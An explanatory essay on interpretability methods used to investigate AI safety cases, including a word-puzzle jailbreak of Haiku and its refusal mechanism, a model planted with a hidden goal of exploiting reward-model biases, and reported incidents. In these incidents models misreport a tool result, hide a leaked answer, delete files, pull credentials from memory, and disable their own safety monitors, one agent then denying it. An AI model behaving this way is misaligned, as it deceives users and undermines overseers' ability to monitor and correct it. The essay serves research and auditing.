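### A harmful answer that turned into a refusal

Lindsey and colleagues traced a jailbreak that asked how to make a weapon whose name was hidden in a word puzzle. Haiku solved the puzzle, wrote a sentence of general information about making the weapon, and then declined to give details. When the researchers asked directly, it refused immediately.

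In the graph for the direct request, features for the weapon and the word "make" together activated features for making that weapon. These activated features for dangerous requests, then features for harmful requests and refusals in general, which promoted "I", the usual first word of a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the refusal directions found in earlier studies may represent harm in general rather than refusal itself.

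In the puzzle version, separate groups of features each promoted part of the hidden word, and the parts combined only in the output probabilities. The graph shows no feature for the weapon before the model had written its name, so the refusal features had nothing to respond to. Zhao and colleagues found a different pattern in other jailbreaks, where the harmfulness signal stayed high while the refusal signal fell.

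It is harder to explain why the model didn't refuse as soon as it had written the word, because an attribution graph includes only active features and so can't show why a refusal feature was inactive. Lindsey and colleagues compared this run with one in which the model refused. They found two features related to harm or refusal that were active on the word, but only at about 30% and 10% of their maximum activations in the refused run. They proposed that the model had represented the weapon and a request for instructions without combining the two. The features for making the weapon became active only after the model had restated the request in its answer.

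To test this, they activated one of those features on the hidden word, at ten times its later level. Features for harmful requests became active, and the model could then refuse immediately. Activating features for the weapon in general raised the probability of refusal from almost nothing to only 6%, and never made it the most likely response. Drawing more attention to the weapon therefore isn't enough to make the model likely to refuse. But a tenfold activation, like strong steering, shows only what the missing combination could do.

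Once the model had restated the request, it had about a 5% chance of refusing immediately. A few words later, about 30% of continuations avoided giving specifics. After the first specific detail, the model almost always continued to the end of the clause or sentence. It refused at the start of the next sentence, with the word "However". Features for harmful requests and features for new sentences had together promoted that word.

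Lindsey and colleagues set the new-sentence features to zero to test their role. With attention patterns fixed, the model mostly dropped "However" and refused directly. When attention could respond to the change, the model kept answering the harmful request. The features therefore seem to influence the refusal mainly through their effect on attention, which the graph leaves out. The researchers also altered the prompt so that the model wrote without sentence breaks, and the jailbreak became somewhat more effective, as their explanation predicts.

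The evidence is therefore stronger on when the model starts refusing than on which components cause the refusal, and it comes from only one prompt. Changing one word of the puzzle made the model likely to refuse right after restating the request, and the explanation doesn't account for this.

### A goal that researchers planted

Nobody knew in advance what a correct trace of the harmful answer would contain. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, so that they would know what in its training caused its behavior. The goal was to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They first trained the model on fictional documents about a study of these biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to act on some of the biases and penalized it for mentioning them. The model also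 began to act on biases that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general goal rather than a list of habits.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a new transcoder for this model on text that included the fictional documents but no conversations. One feature responded almost exclusively to the study and its biases. They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements, each laid out as a conversation with an assistant. The feature was active in all 100, but in only one when they removed the conversation format. Five related features followed a similar pattern, though less consistently.

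They traced several of the biased answers and found these features in each graph. Then they suppressed the features and measured the results:

| Behavior | Trained directly | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem it has just written | No | 48% | 12% |
| Telling a user who asked about law schools to call 9-1-1 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the same user to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
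| Naming the best ingredient for soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

The researchers knew the planted goal, but they still had to find where the model computed these answers. In the soup example, most of the support for "chocolate" came from features unrelated to reward models, such as one for herbs. These features promoted chocolate directly, while the path through the bias features was weak. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training had built a fixed habit of mentioning chocolate in recipes and had also strengthened the general goal.

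Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", but this doesn't show that the weaker path was necessary. The researchers usually suppress features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which pushes against the answer as well as removing support for it. Setting the features to zero would be a fairer test of what they normally contribute. The same caution applies to the percentages in the table.

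### Searching without knowing the goal

Lindsey and colleagues knew what they were looking for, which made the features much easier to recognize. Marks and colleagues had run a harder test, a blind audit in which four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal, using SAEs, behavioral tests and searches of the training data. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its replies, and didn't find the goal.

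This result is encouraging for audits with full access but weak evidence for tracing. The successful teams could search the documents that had taught the model about the biases, so the result doesn't show how they would have done with the weights alone. Anthropic also published a separate replication of the model, in which researchers again found a relevant feature, but they didn't repeat the audit and were unsure whether the feature would have helped a team discover the goal.

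*AuditBench* (2026) tested auditing tools on models with hidden behaviors, using an AI agent as the investigator. The most successful tools worked only through conversation with the model. Tools that read internal activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models that had learned their behavior from synthetic documents, but the rate stayed close to 34% on models that had learned from example conversations. The model in the blind audit had also learned about the biases from documents, so it may be a favorable case for methods that read activations.

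An audit of a planted behavior may also be a poor guide to behavior that developers didn't intend. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that researchers plant these behaviors with narrow fine-tuning, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps find them would help find ones that arise naturally.

Failing to find a hidden goal is weak evidence that a model doesn't have one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous goal, and that tracing would reveal such a goal 25% of the time, with no false positives. If tracing finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 7.7% (0.075/0.975). These numbers are hypothetical, but Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their own method would very likely miss important computation.

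### A false report about a tool

By 2026 Anthropic was using these methods to assess models before release. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case where tracing changed the initial diagnosis. Testers gave the model a math problem whose answer was 491 and a faulty tool that returned 492. The model told the user the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active in the transcript, so the investigators considered whether the model was deliberately misleading the user.

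An attribution graph suggested a more benign cause. The model had already computed 491 while reading the question. When it wrote the reply, one mechanism promoted 492 based on the tool's result, but a stronger one promoted 491 based on the earlier computation.

The investigators then found that the deception features were active on the tokens after the false report, so this activity can't have caused it. They also used an activation oracle, a copy of the model they had fine-tuned to describe activations in words. On the token after "491", the oracle described a deceptive response. When the investigators had the model write the user's next message, it produced questions such as "are you sure?" Anthropic concludes that the model took the number from its earlier computation and only afterwards represented its report as misleading.

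The graph is good evidence of where 491 came from but weaker evidence of intent, because a model that meant to mislead the user would also have to get the number from somewhere. Anthropic's checks in this case didn't include an intervention. Suppressing the precomputed answer would show whether the model then reports 492, and suppressing any deception features active before the reply would show whether they contributed to it.

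### Features that inhibit the behavior they represent

Anthropic went further with interventions in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Earlier versions of the model had sometimes taken destructive actions while working on code, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. The investigators cut real transcripts just before such an action and had the model continue from there, much as Merrill and Srivastava did with reasoning traces. They then steered the model with directions for emotions and personality traits, and with SAE features.

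Steering toward calm, positive emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while steering toward negative emotions, or toward traits like caution, had the opposite effects. In the unsteered transcripts, positive emotions were also stronger and negative ones weaker just before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think. This agreement is better evidence than steering alone, because the directions also vary in the expected way when nobody intervenes. However, the investigators chose the candidates by their apparent meaning, so they could have missed a cause without a recognizable theme.

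A feature's label is a poor guide to its effect. In another transcript, the model lacked the credentials for a task and tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active at the time. Weakening this feature made the model stop looking for credentials and pursue the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the search for credentials, but because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused.

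Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the action and its wrongness. In some other transcripts, moderate strengthening made the unwanted action more common, while greater strengthening suppressed it. A gradient measured at the feature's normal level would predict only the increase. The production model here behaves like the functions Bilodeau and colleagues constructed to show that a single score can't predict the effect of further changes.

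Tracing the behavior back to training was harder. Cheating on tasks and going beyond what the user had asked for became more common after the later stages of training, while destructive actions became slightly less common. The investigators couldn't attribute these changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect often changed during training. They also found no clear relation between how much training had shifted a feature and how strongly it affected behavior. In some cases a simple text search did better, finding training examples that had directly rewarded similar actions.

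In another transcript, an early version of the model concealed that it had seen an answer it wasn't supposed to read. Its database query had been too broad and returned the answer. The model submitted that answer and widened its stated margin of error so that the result would look less suspicious. Its written reasoning already revealed this plan, but the features added evidence about timing. None of the worrying ones were active during the query, and features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. That supports the view that the model retrieved the answer by accident, though the SAE may lack a feature for the relevant intention.

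Long transcripts make this work slow. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. One remedy is to average the residual stream over a whole turn before training the SAE. When a language model compared the two sets of features as descriptions of a turn, it preferred the averaged ones 77% of the time. The averaged features were less useful for identifying which of ten turns they came from, at 74% compared with 95%. They may help an investigator decide which turn to examine, but averaging removes the order of events within the turn, which was crucial in the faulty-tool and leaked-answer cases.

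### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents that call for this kind of investigation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on October 3, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Its instructions told it not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor while copying code from another project. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports that one agent then denied what it had done.

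OpenAI said it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation. It hadn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. The Korea Times summary describes the agents' actions but no analysis of the models' internal features, though a news summary could easily omit one. OpenAI has suitable tools, including the latent attribution method that Dupre la Tour and Mossing developed for misaligned completions.

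Researchers could test the two explanations for the first agent by cutting the transcript just before it switched off the alerts, removing the instruction about messages, and sampling new continuations. If the agent had applied the instruction too broadly, it should now leave the alerts on. Researchers could also keep the instruction but replace the security alerts with routine notifications. An agent that was only trying to avoid sending messages should switch those off just as often, while one that was evading oversight should usually leave them on.

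The second agent's denial needs a separate trace because it may have been a mistake. The agent could have copied code that lacked the monitor without representing the removal. Researchers could compare its activations during the denial with those from a matched run in which the monitor stayed in place. If they found a difference that tracked the removal, they could patch it from one run into the other and see whether the agent's answer changed. A change would show that the information could affect the answer, but the agent lied only if it also represented the removal and gave a false answer anyway.
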